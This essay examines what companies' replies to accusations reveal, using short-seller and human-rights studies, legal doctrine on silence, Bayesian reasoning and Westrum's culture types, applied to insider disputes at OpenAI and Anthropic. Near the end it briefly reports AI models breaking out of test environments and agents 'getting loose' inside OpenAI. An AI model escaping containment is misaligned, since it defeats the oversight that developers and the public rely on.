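*Responding to Activist Short Sellers* (Brendel and Ryans, 2021) covers 351 reports that 25 short sellers published between 1996 and 2018 about companies listed in the United States. More than half alleged securities fraud. Brendel and Ryans recorded any reply within two weeks and then followed what happened to each company. Companies replied to 31% of the reports, sometimes in more than one way.

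| Reply | Share of reports | Later enforcement action | Delisted | Acquired | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 28% | 3% | 26% | 22% | 49% |
| Additional information | 12% | 2% | 30% | 23% | 44% |
| Lawsuit, filed or threatened | 6% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Internal investigation | 4% | 29% | 50% | 7% | 14% |
| No reply | 69% | 7% | 24% | 15% | 55% |

"Enforcement action" here means one that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, brought over a company's accounting. It is the outcome closest to a finding that the short seller was right. Brendel and Ryans read the enforcement releases that followed the reports and found that 64% dealt with issues the short seller had raised. Delisting, when a company's shares stop trading on the exchange, is a less precise sign of trouble. An acquisition can mean that the company was in distress or that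 it was healthy and somebody wanted to buy it.

The outcome percentages run across each row, so 3% of the companies that issued a denial later faced enforcement. In a few places the paper's text reads them the other way round, as if only 3% of the companies that faced enforcement had issued a denial. Those are different quantities, and a likelihood ratio needs the second kind. The rounded percentages imply that 22 companies faced enforcement, which is enough to work out rough ratios:

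| Reply | Among the 22 companies that faced enforcement | Among the other 329 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 3 companies (14%) | 29% | About 0.5 |
| Internal investigation | 4 companies (18%) | 3% | About 6 |
| No reply | 16 companies (73%) | 69% | About 1.1 |

Investors could learn almost nothing from a company's silence. Starting from even odds, its ratio of 1.1 raises the estimate only from 50% to about 52%. The odds of enforcement were roughly half as high after a denial, but that figure depends on three companies, and two or three more would have eliminated the difference. After accounting for differences between the companies, Brendel and Ryans found no statistically significant link between silence or denial and any outcome they examined.

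Announcing an internal investigation was by far the worst sign, although it sounds neutral and responsible. Of the 14 companies that did so, only three announced that the investigation had cleared them. Six disclosed wrongdoing, and the other five never released the results and were delisted. The investigations probably didn't cause these outcomes, because companies tended to investigate when the accusation already looked credible to their own directors. Hiring outside lawyers to search a company's books is expensive, and the law of Delaware, where most listed US companies are incorporated, requires directors to investigate only when there are clear warning signs of fraud or other crime.

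Suing can suggest that a company has nothing to hide, because a lawsuit is expensive and lets the accuser demand internal documents. But Brendel and Ryans point out that a guilty company can also sue as a bluff, hoping that the short seller will withdraw the report to avoid legal costs. None of the roughly 20 companies that sued or threatened to sue later faced SEC enforcement, but half were delisted. Brendel and Ryans hadn't predicted this, and the link with delisting faded once they allowed for which short seller had written the report. They suggest that badly damaged companies may sue to recover their losses.

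A regulator can also find against a company after a convincing denial. In August 2019 the analyst Harry Markopolos accused General Electric of accounting fraud, and its shares fell 11% in a day. The company rebutted his claims and the shares recovered. The SEC investigated and found violations related to issues in his report, and General Electric paid $200 million to settle the case in December 2020. The settlement doesn't show that Markopolos was right about everything.

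None of the companies in the sample simply admitted that the short seller was right. The researchers knew of one company that had, the Spanish wi-fi company Gowex, but it wasn't in the sample because it wasn't listed in the United States. Its chief executive confessed in 2014 to falsifying its accounts.

### Companies that fought back

Some short sellers treat a company's anger as good news. One told a newspaper in 1989, "The louder they scream, the better the short." In *Go Down Fighting* (2012), the economist Owen Lamont studied 327 events between 1977 and 2002 in which a total of 266 companies fought their short sellers. In some, the company accused short sellers of lying or conspiring, and in others it sued them or asked the authorities to investigate. In a smaller number, the company tried to make short selling harder, for example by asking shareholders not to lend out their shares.

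Over the following year, these companies' shares trailed the market by an average of 2.34 percentage points a month. The gap shrank afterwards but lasted for years. The difference between companies that only made hostile statements and those that took legal or technical action was not statistically significant. Companies that alleged a conspiracy trailed the market by 4.4 points a month, against 1.7 for companies that accused short sellers of spreading falsehoods. This might mean that attacking the accuser is a worse sign than disputing the claim, but there were only 29 conspiracy cases.

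Lamont begins with Solv-Ex, which said it could extract oil cheaply from tar sands. When short sellers called it a fraud in 1996, the company urged shareholders to take possession of their share certificates, hired private investigators and sued a prominent critic. It went bankrupt the next year, and a court later ruled that it had defrauded investors. Lamont also describes 1989 congressional hearings where officials of three companies complained about short sellers. Prosecutors later charged the presidents of two of the companies with fraud, and the SEC found that the third had made false and misleading statements.

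However, he attributes the low returns mostly to companies obstructing short sellers. A short seller bets against a company by borrowing its shares and selling them. If the company makes borrowing difficult or frightens short sellers off with lawsuits, pessimists can't sell, so the price reflects the views of optimists and drifts down as they learn more. He accepts that a company may fight because it knows its shares are overpriced, but argues that this can't explain why the price takes months or years to fall, since investors could draw the same conclusion on the day the fight began.

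Lamont also writes that later events usually vindicate the short sellers in these public battles. That may be true, but he supports it with examples instead of a count, and he didn't compare these companies with others that kept quiet when short sellers attacked them. Without that comparison, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for fighting back. Brendel and Ryans studied both groups and found that, over the year starting two days after a report, shares in companies that replied lost 29% relative to what the researchers expected, while shares in companies that stayed silent lost 31%. A good part of the bad performance Lamont found may therefore be typical of companies that short sellers choose to attack, whether or not they fight back.

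### From short sellers to AI insiders

These findings may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies answered 52% of the short-seller reports that coincided with the largest falls in their share price, but only 24% of the rest. They were also more likely to reply when a report contained new evidence, and less likely when it offered only opinions about the business. Anyone who compares the companies that replied with those that stayed silent is therefore partly comparing serious accusations with weak ones. An AI company may likewise ignore a blog post because hardly anyone has read it, whereas ignoring posts that reached 100 million people, as Coxon's did, takes a deliberate decision.

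Share prices and delistings also don't measure whether an allegation is true, because investors can believe a false report and an honest company can fail. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in 2024, so its answer to Leike was presumably meant for its staff, customers and private investors. Even enforcement is a poor test of most insider claims. The SEC can compare a company's accounts with its bank records, but no regulator has records that would show whether safety culture has "taken a backseat".

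The accusers also differ. A short seller makes money when the target's shares fall and chooses targets that already look overpriced or manipulated. But a short seller who publishes repeatedly needs a reputation for accuracy, or investors will stop reacting. An insider usually makes one accusation and may lose money by making it, as Markov could have when he supported the case against OpenAI while holding its shares. Some insiders want revenge or now work for a competitor. These differences affect the odds before the company replies, so the fact that short sellers are often right doesn't make an AI researcher's accusation more likely to be true.

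The study's categories are also too broad to separate replies that contradict the damaging facts from replies that don't, which is the distinction that matters most in insider disputes. Brendel and Ryans count any hostile response as a denial, even one that only insults the short seller, so many replies in that group may have left the facts uncontradicted. The companies that gave additional information come closer to a specific denial, and about as few of them later faced enforcement, but that comparison involves a single enforcement case, which is too little evidence to conclude that details don't matter.

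The result about internal investigations applies poorly to OpenAI, which hired WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The short sellers' targets could have done nothing, and most did nothing. After dismissing Altman and taking him back, OpenAI would probably have needed some kind of review whether or not he had misled the old directors, so its decision to hold one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. What OpenAI published afterwards is better evidence.

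### Replies to campaigners and journalists

No study seems to have compared companies' replies to whistleblowers with what later proved true. The closest large study covers replies to critical reports by campaign groups and journalists. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit, asks companies to respond to allegations against them and publishes their answers in full. *Company Responses to Human Rights Reports* (Kamminga, 2015) counted the answers to 1,877 of these requests, made between 2005 and January 2014. Companies answered 70% of them, more than twice the rate at which they answer short sellers.

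The way the Centre asks probably explains much of the difference. Its staff send follow-up messages and telephone officials at several levels of the company, and the public can see who hasn't answered. Kamminga, a former trustee of the Centre, treats a failure to reply after all that as a deliberate choice. This is more reasonable than treating a missed call from one reporter the same way, but choosing not to reply still isn't an admission.

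Information technology companies answered 68% of requests, close to the average, but individual companies varied widely. Microsoft answered nine of its 12 requests, and Apple answered only four of its 12. If six of the reports about Apple were right and six were wrong, then Apple, which ignored eight, must have ignored at least two of the wrong ones. Even in the most incriminating case, in which it ignored all six accurate reports, it would have been only three times as likely to ignore an accurate report as a wrong one. Shell answered 91% of its 34 requests, so a reader could in principle learn far more from its silence.

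The study can't show how much more, because Kamminga didn't examine whether the allegations were true. The Centre itself warns in *Company Response Mechanism* that a company's response rate doesn't reflect its actual conduct. In a later summary, Kamminga adds that companies may learn to raise their rates by having their public relations departments send routine replies. Rewarding companies simply for answering will probably encourage such replies.

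He also describes two companies that changed their policies in response to campaigners, to protect their reputations, although the accusations were not equally accurate. Nike's chief executive admitted in 1998 that the public had come to associate its products with slave wages and forced overtime. In 1995 Greenpeace called for a boycott of Shell over its plan to sink a disused oil storage buoy in the Atlantic, and Shell's petrol sales in Germany fell by 20%. Greenpeace's campaign turned out to have relied on wrong figures.

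### What silence means

Courts have had to decide when a jury may hear that someone stayed silent. In June 1971 police in Washington arrested a man named Hale for robbery and told him he had a right to remain silent. When they found $158 on him and asked where it came from, he didn't answer. At his trial he said his estranged wife had given him most of it to buy money orders, and the prosecutor made him admit that he hadn't told the police this.

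In *United States v. Hale* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that the prosecutor shouldn't have brought up the defendant's silence during police questioning. The justices reasoned that an innocent man might also keep quiet after hearing that anything he said could be used against him. They wrote that nothing indicated "which interpretation is more probably correct", which amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1. They also worried that jurors would give the silence much more weight than it deserved, even after he explained it.

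According to the same opinion, failing to dispute an accusation suggests agreement only if it would have been natural to object. The right to silence also protects suspects most strongly when they are in custody. According to the Ninth Circuit's notes on jury instructions, the Supreme Court held in 2013 that prosecutors could use a man's silence as evidence of guilt when he wasn't in custody and hadn't claimed the right.

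Unlike Hale, a company that receives a reporter's email isn't under arrest, and it has staff whose job is to answer. Companies would naturally object to many accusations, so their silence can sometimes be stronger evidence than Hale's was. But companies also have reasons to stay quiet about claims they could easily rebut. Brendel told CUHK Business School that just acknowledging a short seller's report can suggest to investors that it is partly true. A reply can also bring a story to people who would otherwise never have seen it.

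A company that didn't answer a reporter may have answered elsewhere, so a reader should check before drawing a conclusion from its silence. In February 2025 users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, found an instruction telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI engineer, confirmed on X that the instruction had existed, said the company had removed it, and blamed a new employee. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's representatives hadn't immediately responded to its request for comment, which it sent outside normal working hours. Someone who saw only that line might have thought xAI was avoiding the question, when Babuschkin had already confirmed that the instruction existed.

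An automatic reply carries even less information than silence. When Reuters asked xAI about Grok producing sexualised images of children, it received the message "Legacy Media Lies", according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. IO+ reports that AFP got the same answer. A machine sends this message whether the story is right or wrong, so although it sounds like a general denial, it isn't evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1).

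Silence is most informative when the company knew about the charge, had time to check it, usually answers similar charges and could easily have disproved this one. If those conditions held perfectly, innocent companies would always respond and silence would prove guilt, which follows from Grossman and Milgrom's argument. OpenAI's dispute with the Financial Times over the Preparedness team met several of these conditions, because OpenAI was already issuing a statement on that subject. Its failure to add that the same people still worked together is therefore stronger evidence for the charge than a press office's failure to return a call.

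### Treating every reply as guilt

In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who had heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their judges reasoned. The judges took either a wicked or a good life as proof of guilt, since they reasoned that witches pretend to be virtuous. They also treated both fear and a lack of fear in prison as signs of guilt. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, uses Spee's account to show why it is wrong to count every possible observation in favour of the same belief.

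A denial, a vague answer and silence can't all be evidence for the allegation. Yet it is easy to assume that a company that denies the charge is lying, one that answers vaguely is using its lawyers to avoid the question, and one that says nothing has no defence. Any of these may be true of a particular company.

The three replies in the invented example can't all count towards guilt. Their probabilities must add up to 100% whether the claim is true or false. If every reply were more probable when the claim is true, the total would be higher in that case, which is impossible. So if guilty companies are more often vague and more often silent, innocent ones must be more likely to issue a specific denial, and that denial must lower the reader's estimate of the probability that the claim is true.

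The same rule applies to what the reader expects before the company replies. If the reader starts out thinking the allegation is as likely to be true as false, the example gives a 35% chance of a specific denial, a 45% chance of a vague reply and a 20% chance of silence. Multiplying each chance by the probability the reader would then give the allegation, and adding the results, gives 5% + 30% + 15%, or 50%, the same as the starting estimate. A reader who expects to believe the allegation more strongly however the company responds has made a mistake or should already believe it more strongly.

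LessWrong's entry on the principle explains that a small chance of strong evidence one way can balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. Suppose a company almost never issues a specific denial, even when it is innocent, and never issues a false one. A specific denial would then clear it, and its usual vague answer would count against it only very slightly. A critic could therefore find nearly all of its replies a little suspicious without being inconsistent.

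A reader can also consistently find several of a company's replies incriminating when they concern different allegations. They might think that OpenAI left out an awkward fact in its note about Leike, made too vague a charge against Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and conceded a real wrong by releasing former staff from their exit agreements. The mistake would be to treat the opposite reply as equally damning in each case, and to say that a full account of Leike's computing power would have been "spin" and a detailed charge against the three researchers would have been a smear.

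A company's admirers can make the same mistake in reverse, taking a denial as a refutation, a vague reply as proof of good legal advice, silence as dignity and an admission as a sign of unusual honesty. If no response would have made them think the company more likely to be guilty, its actual response can't be evidence that it is innocent.

Readers who distrust a company completely can avoid the contradiction by giving all its replies a ratio of 1 and ignoring them. Before reading the company's statement, everyone else can write down one realistic reply that would make them think the allegation is less likely to be true and one that would make them think it more likely. A reader who can't think of both should set the reply aside and look for the test logs.

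## What a reply shows about the company's culture

A reply can leave an allegation unsettled and still change what people think of the company. If the invented company answers the claim about its testing by calling the former employee bitter, many readers will conclude that its managers don't like hearing about problems. That is a conclusion about safety culture, the shared habits that decide how people in an organisation handle danger, including whether they report mistakes and whether anyone acts on the reports. The reasoning has three premises:

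1. The company's leaders chose the reply, or at least approved it.
2. Their choice reflects how they treat bad news in general.
3. The way leaders treat bad news is part of the company's safety culture.

The first premise is often false, or true only in a weak sense. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, a marketing firm's article about Coxon's resignation, advises companies to approve short holding statements on sensitive subjects before anything goes wrong. A company that follows this advice may answer an insider with a statement that its executives last saw a year earlier. Leaving the answer to press staff and lawyers is also a choice by the company's leaders, but leaders at nearly every large company make it, so it is weak evidence about the culture of any one company. A message that an executive wrote personally is better evidence.

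The second premise holds only if leaders treat a public accusation much as they treat a problem reported at work. An engineer who tells her manager about a failed test hasn't embarrassed anyone. A resignation post just before a stock market listing brings in lawyers and investors, and some managers who would have thanked the engineer will regard the post as a betrayal. Others may ignore the engineer but be gracious to a famous critic on television. Behaviour in a crisis is still some evidence of a company's culture, because the temptation to hide a problem is greatest when the problem is expensive, but most safety work happens on ordinary days.

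The pressure on a company also varies between crises. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the views of Leike's resignation post at 6.1 million, a small fraction of Coxon's. If Amodei's answer to Coxon seems more conciliatory than OpenAI's answer to Leike, Coxon's larger audience could be part of the reason.

The third premise is close to true by definition. It doesn't establish that a good culture in this sense prevents accidents, and the evidence on that is thin.

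Even if all three premises hold, a few episodes per company make a small sample. Suppose an open company answers critics openly 60% of the time and a secretive one 40%, and a reader starts at even odds. After two open replies and one evasive one, the likelihood ratio is (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 1.5, which raises the probability that the company is open from 50% to 60%. Three open replies would raise it to 77%, if the replies were independent.

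The sample is also skewed, because outsiders mostly hear about the complaints that a company failed to settle internally. One angry resignation a year might come from a company that resolves 49 out of 50 safety complaints, or from a company that resolves none if the other 49 people keep quiet.

A reply can affect a company's culture because staff read it. If a press officer calls a former colleague bitter and no executive objects, the people still working there may reasonably decide to keep their own worries to themselves, whoever wrote the reply.

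### Westrum's three types

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorts organisations by how they handle information, especially unwelcome information. He devised the scheme in 1988, and in 2004 he set it out for people who work on patient safety. In his view, leaders show what they care about through rewards and punishments, and staff adjust.

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
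| What preoccupies leaders | Personal power | Rules and departmental territory | The mission |
| What happens to people who bring bad news | Leaders punish them | Leaders neglect them | Leaders train them to do it |
| What follows a failure | A search for a scapegoat | A search for justice | An inquiry into causes |

Versions of the table differ slightly. Tom Geraghty's *Westrum’s Organisational Cultural Typologies* says messengers are "shot", while DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, says they are "punished". *The “Transparency for Safety” Triangle* recounts how safety specialists later expanded the three types into five steps by replacing the middle one with "reactive", "calculative" and "proactive".

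Westrum acknowledged that he had many case studies but few systematic tests. His best evidence came from Amy Edmondson, who compared eight hospital departments. Staff reported far more errors where nursing supervisors encouraged openness, and the reported rate in the highest department was about ten times that in the lowest. That fits the typology, since people report more when they don't expect punishment. But nobody knew how many errors each department actually made, so the figures don't establish that patients were safer in the open ones. A 1986 study suggested that better cooperation in intensive care units lowered the death rate, but a follow-up failed to confirm it. DORA's surveys link generative culture to better software delivery and higher job satisfaction, but they rely on people describing their own workplaces, and delivering software well isn't the same as keeping it safe.

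Westrum also listed six ways of responding to a sign of trouble. An organisation can suppress the warning, isolate the person who gave it, explain it away through public relations, fix the one case, fix every similar case or look for the underlying cause. He associated the first response with pathological organisations, the next three with bureaucratic ones and the last two with generative ones.

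This list shows why a press statement is poor evidence of a company's type. Almost any statement to a reporter is public relations, so a reader who judged by statements alone would call nearly every company bureaucratic. The type depends on what people do besides talking. In 1999 a urologist at Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts noticed that two patients with prostate cancer had earlier been given the all-clear. The hospital checked 279 biopsies and found 20 wrong diagnoses. It then announced an outside audit of about 6,000 more, told the state authorities and wrote 88,000 letters to patients. The letters were public relations too, but a hospital that wanted to hide the problem wouldn't have looked for more cases.

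A reply can sometimes place a company more precisely by revealing what it did. Meta fixed one case by deleting particular passages from its chatbot guidelines, while OpenAI came closer to fixing every similar case when it released people who had already signed its exit agreements. Neither action shows what happens to an employee who raises a problem in a meeting. The departments Edmondson studied differed a great deal from one another, so a company's safety researchers may work in quite a different climate from the press office that answers reporters.

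### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Coxon made different charges against his two employers. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible.

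The former employee, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, was warning about what the company might do rather than exposing a hidden incident. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would have to, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to argue that he was trying to raise their value.

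Hubinger answered within hours. The journalist Yashar Ali shared Hubinger's post at 04:24 GMT on 9 September, when it was still the evening of the 8th in California (Ali 2026). Anthropic's spokesperson later gave a rather different answer.

| Subject | Hubinger's own remarks | Anthropic's spokesperson |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, though current models are low-risk | "Unprecedented risks", with no figure |
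| Aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people | No plan yet, and not clearly on track for one | Unanswered |
| Anthropic's conduct | It is "trying its best" | It has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" |
| Slowing down | Not in his post | Support for a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace releases |

Hubinger's post uses both "I" and "we". He explicitly gives the 10% as his own estimate. "We do not yet have a plan" is a statement about Anthropic from the person who leads the relevant work, but he wasn't speaking on the company's behalf. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader who supported Coxon, said he was writing in a personal capacity.

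Hubinger's agreement with Coxon is also easy to overstate. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and immediately turned to the belief that AI could kill everyone. He didn't repeat Coxon's charge that neither company was acting responsibly, and "trying its best" is hard to reconcile with that charge. Joe Benton, a third Anthropic researcher, went further and called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

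The favourable reading is that Anthropic tolerates open dissent. While the company was preparing to sell shares, three of its researchers publicly supported a man who had just accused it of gambling with people's lives, and it doesn't appear to have punished any of them. ContentGrip's article treats colleagues who agree with a critic as a bigger communications problem than the critic, so a company that cared only about its image would have wanted them to stay quiet. Sceptics reply that talk of extinction makes a company's products sound powerful. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) also reports this suspicion. It might explain the talk of extinction, but it doesn't explain well why anyone would tell prospective investors that the company has no plan.

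Hubinger had also been saying much the same thing inside the company. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), which he published under his username in November, is adapted from a document he had written for colleagues about a month earlier. He thought current models were fairly well aligned but was very worried about later ones. He thanked Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders, among others, for discussion and feedback. So at least one leader had probably encountered the argument in private, and Anthropic had let him publish it.

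He also thanked Marks and Benton. The three researchers who backed Coxon had therefore discussed the question together long before he resigned, so they shouldn't count as three independent witnesses to the risk. Their agreement is better evidence that the worry was common among Anthropic's safety staff.

The same history makes the episode a fairly easy test of tolerance. Amodei had signed the July letter about pacing AI development, according to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'*. An employee risks little by saying in public what the chief executive has already endorsed. A harder test would be someone at Anthropic revealing a failed safety check that the company had kept quiet about, and staying in the job.

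The unfavourable reading is that everyone agreed and nothing changed. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accuses Anthropic's staff of declaring that they "have no interest in stopping". This is his interpretation, as neither post he quotes contains such a declaration. The Next Web saw the company as trapped rather than hypocritical, because stopping alone would leave the lead to the least worried competitor.

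A more careful critic, CA23 (2026), inferred the company's strategy from its actions in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*. On this account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and plans to pause at that point and spend its lead on alignment research. If that is right, Hubinger's agreement didn't challenge the strategy, which already assumes that the danger is real and alignment is unsolved.

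Calls for restraint aren't enough to show what a company's culture is like. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #81* that chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's post. But a company that supports a slowdown binding everyone gives up little until its rivals agree to it. Shortly before Coxon left, Anthropic had also said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Delaying a launch at its own expense, with a rival ready to go ahead, would be much better evidence that it meant this.

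The evidence in this case that Anthropic tolerates dissent is considerably stronger than the evidence that it acts on it. In Westrum's terms, Anthropic didn't punish the messengers. But leaders can agree with everything a messenger says and still neglect them by not acting on it, which is Westrum's bureaucratic pattern. Mowshowitz (2026) came to a similar view in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calling the company's safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)".

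### Tom Cunningham and Jason Kwon

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in September 2025. Wired reported in December that his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Unnamed sources told the magazine that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on economic harms such as job losses, and that at least one other member of the team had left.

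eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) quotes both of OpenAI's answers. Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff on Slack after Cunningham had gone. He said his view of hard subjects was "not that we shouldn't talk about them". But OpenAI was "not just a research institution", he went on. It was also putting the technology into the world, and so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

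A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, replied publicly that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. He said the team's analysis was rigorous and covered possible disruptions as well as benefits.

Friedlander's statement could be entirely true without answering the complaint, because a team can grow while its managers become more selective about what it publishes. Kwon addressed the complaint much more directly. He denied that hard subjects were off limits, then gave a reason for OpenAI to handle them differently from a university. Cunningham could fairly have read that as confirming the tension he described. Kwon may equally have meant that a company that warns about job losses should also help address them, which is reasonable.

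The two replies differ in candour but don't contradict each other. Some difference is normal, since staff know the background and can argue back, while a press statement has to make sense to strangers. A contradiction would be far more serious, for example if Kwon had told staff that he was holding back a paper on unemployment and Friedlander had told Wired that OpenAI never held anything back, but the published extracts contain nothing close to that.

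The gap between what OpenAI told its staff and what it told the public is mixed evidence about its culture. A senior executive discussed the substance of the disagreement with staff, and the quoted passages don't attack Cunningham. Many companies handle an unwelcome message worse than that. But OpenAI gave the public only the reassuring part, and an economist can't tell from "take agency for the outcomes" whether an awkward result will get through review.

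OpenAI's later publications support each side in part. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) published workforce proposals with an introduction, signed by Chatterji, that argued access to AI should be a right. A chief economist can do both research and advocacy, but his signature makes Cunningham's worry about mixing them easy to understand. OpenAI then published a longer policy paper that about three dozen of its researchers wrote with the policy team, according to The Deep View's *Inside OpenAI's case for an AI New Deal*. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once* shows that the paper took economic disruption seriously enough to propose safety nets that expand automatically.

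That paper is good evidence against the broad claim that OpenAI won't discuss economic harm. It is weaker evidence against Cunningham's narrower complaint, because a policy paper is advocacy, and OpenAI can propose help for displaced workers without reporting how many people ChatGPT has displaced. OpenAI now also brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own work. Their contracts would be worth seeing, particularly any clause on who decides whether a finding is published.

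Comparing a company's internal messages with its public statements may become less useful. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Amodei used to think aloud on Slack and trust employees to keep it confidential, a habit that became risky as Anthropic grew. In March 2026 he apologised after a memo leaked in which he had called OpenAI's staff "gullible" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). Executives who expect leaks will start writing to staff the way they write to reporters, so the two accounts will match more closely even though the executives are no more candid.

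### Signs that carry more weight than tone

A press office can write a humble or angry statement in an afternoon. Other signs of how a company treats bad news are harder to stage, though outsiders can see only part of each.

| Sign | What outsiders can see | What usually stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| The company corrects its errors before anyone asks | The correction and its date | What prompted it, and the errors nobody disclosed |
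| The person who spoke keeps their job and their freedom to speak | Dismissals, departures and later public remarks | Lost promotions, and people who complained only to a manager |
| Internal and public accounts match | Leaked messages and court exhibits | Nearly all other messages |
| Earlier statements survive later records | The comparison, once records come out | The records themselves, often for years |

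The disclosures of summer 2026 show that the first sign can be hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their own models had broken out of test environments, which counts in their favour. But Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep its part secret. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complain that agents had been getting loose inside OpenAI since May, and that the August investigations revealed something much worse than the first announcements had implied. They are committed opponents of the technology, and OpenAI deserves credit for letting METR investigate. It would help to know which of the later details OpenAI already knew in July.

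The easiest sign to follow is what happens to the person who spoke, but it takes time. Korbak wrote in September that he was glad OpenAI let him criticise it, and within weeks the company dismissed him, for reasons still in dispute. That is a reason to check again in a year whether Hubinger, Marks and Benton still work at Anthropic and still speak freely. A departure may mean nothing, since researchers change jobs often. Many more people raise concerns only with a manager, and outsiders will rarely learn what happens to them. A confidential staff survey by an independent body could reach them, if the company agreed to publish the results.

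Comparing old statements with later records is the most reliable check, but it is unfair to whichever company has had its files opened. Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's private journals and emails public, and some of the company's earlier statements held up against them while others didn't. Anthropic hasn't been through a comparable trial, so its cleaner record on this point is partly luck. It has at least made more statements that someone can check later. By late October it had filed its prospectus with the SEC. Unlike Hubinger's post, the prospectus is an official company statement. It must describe the risks to Anthropic's business, and investors can sue over what it contains.
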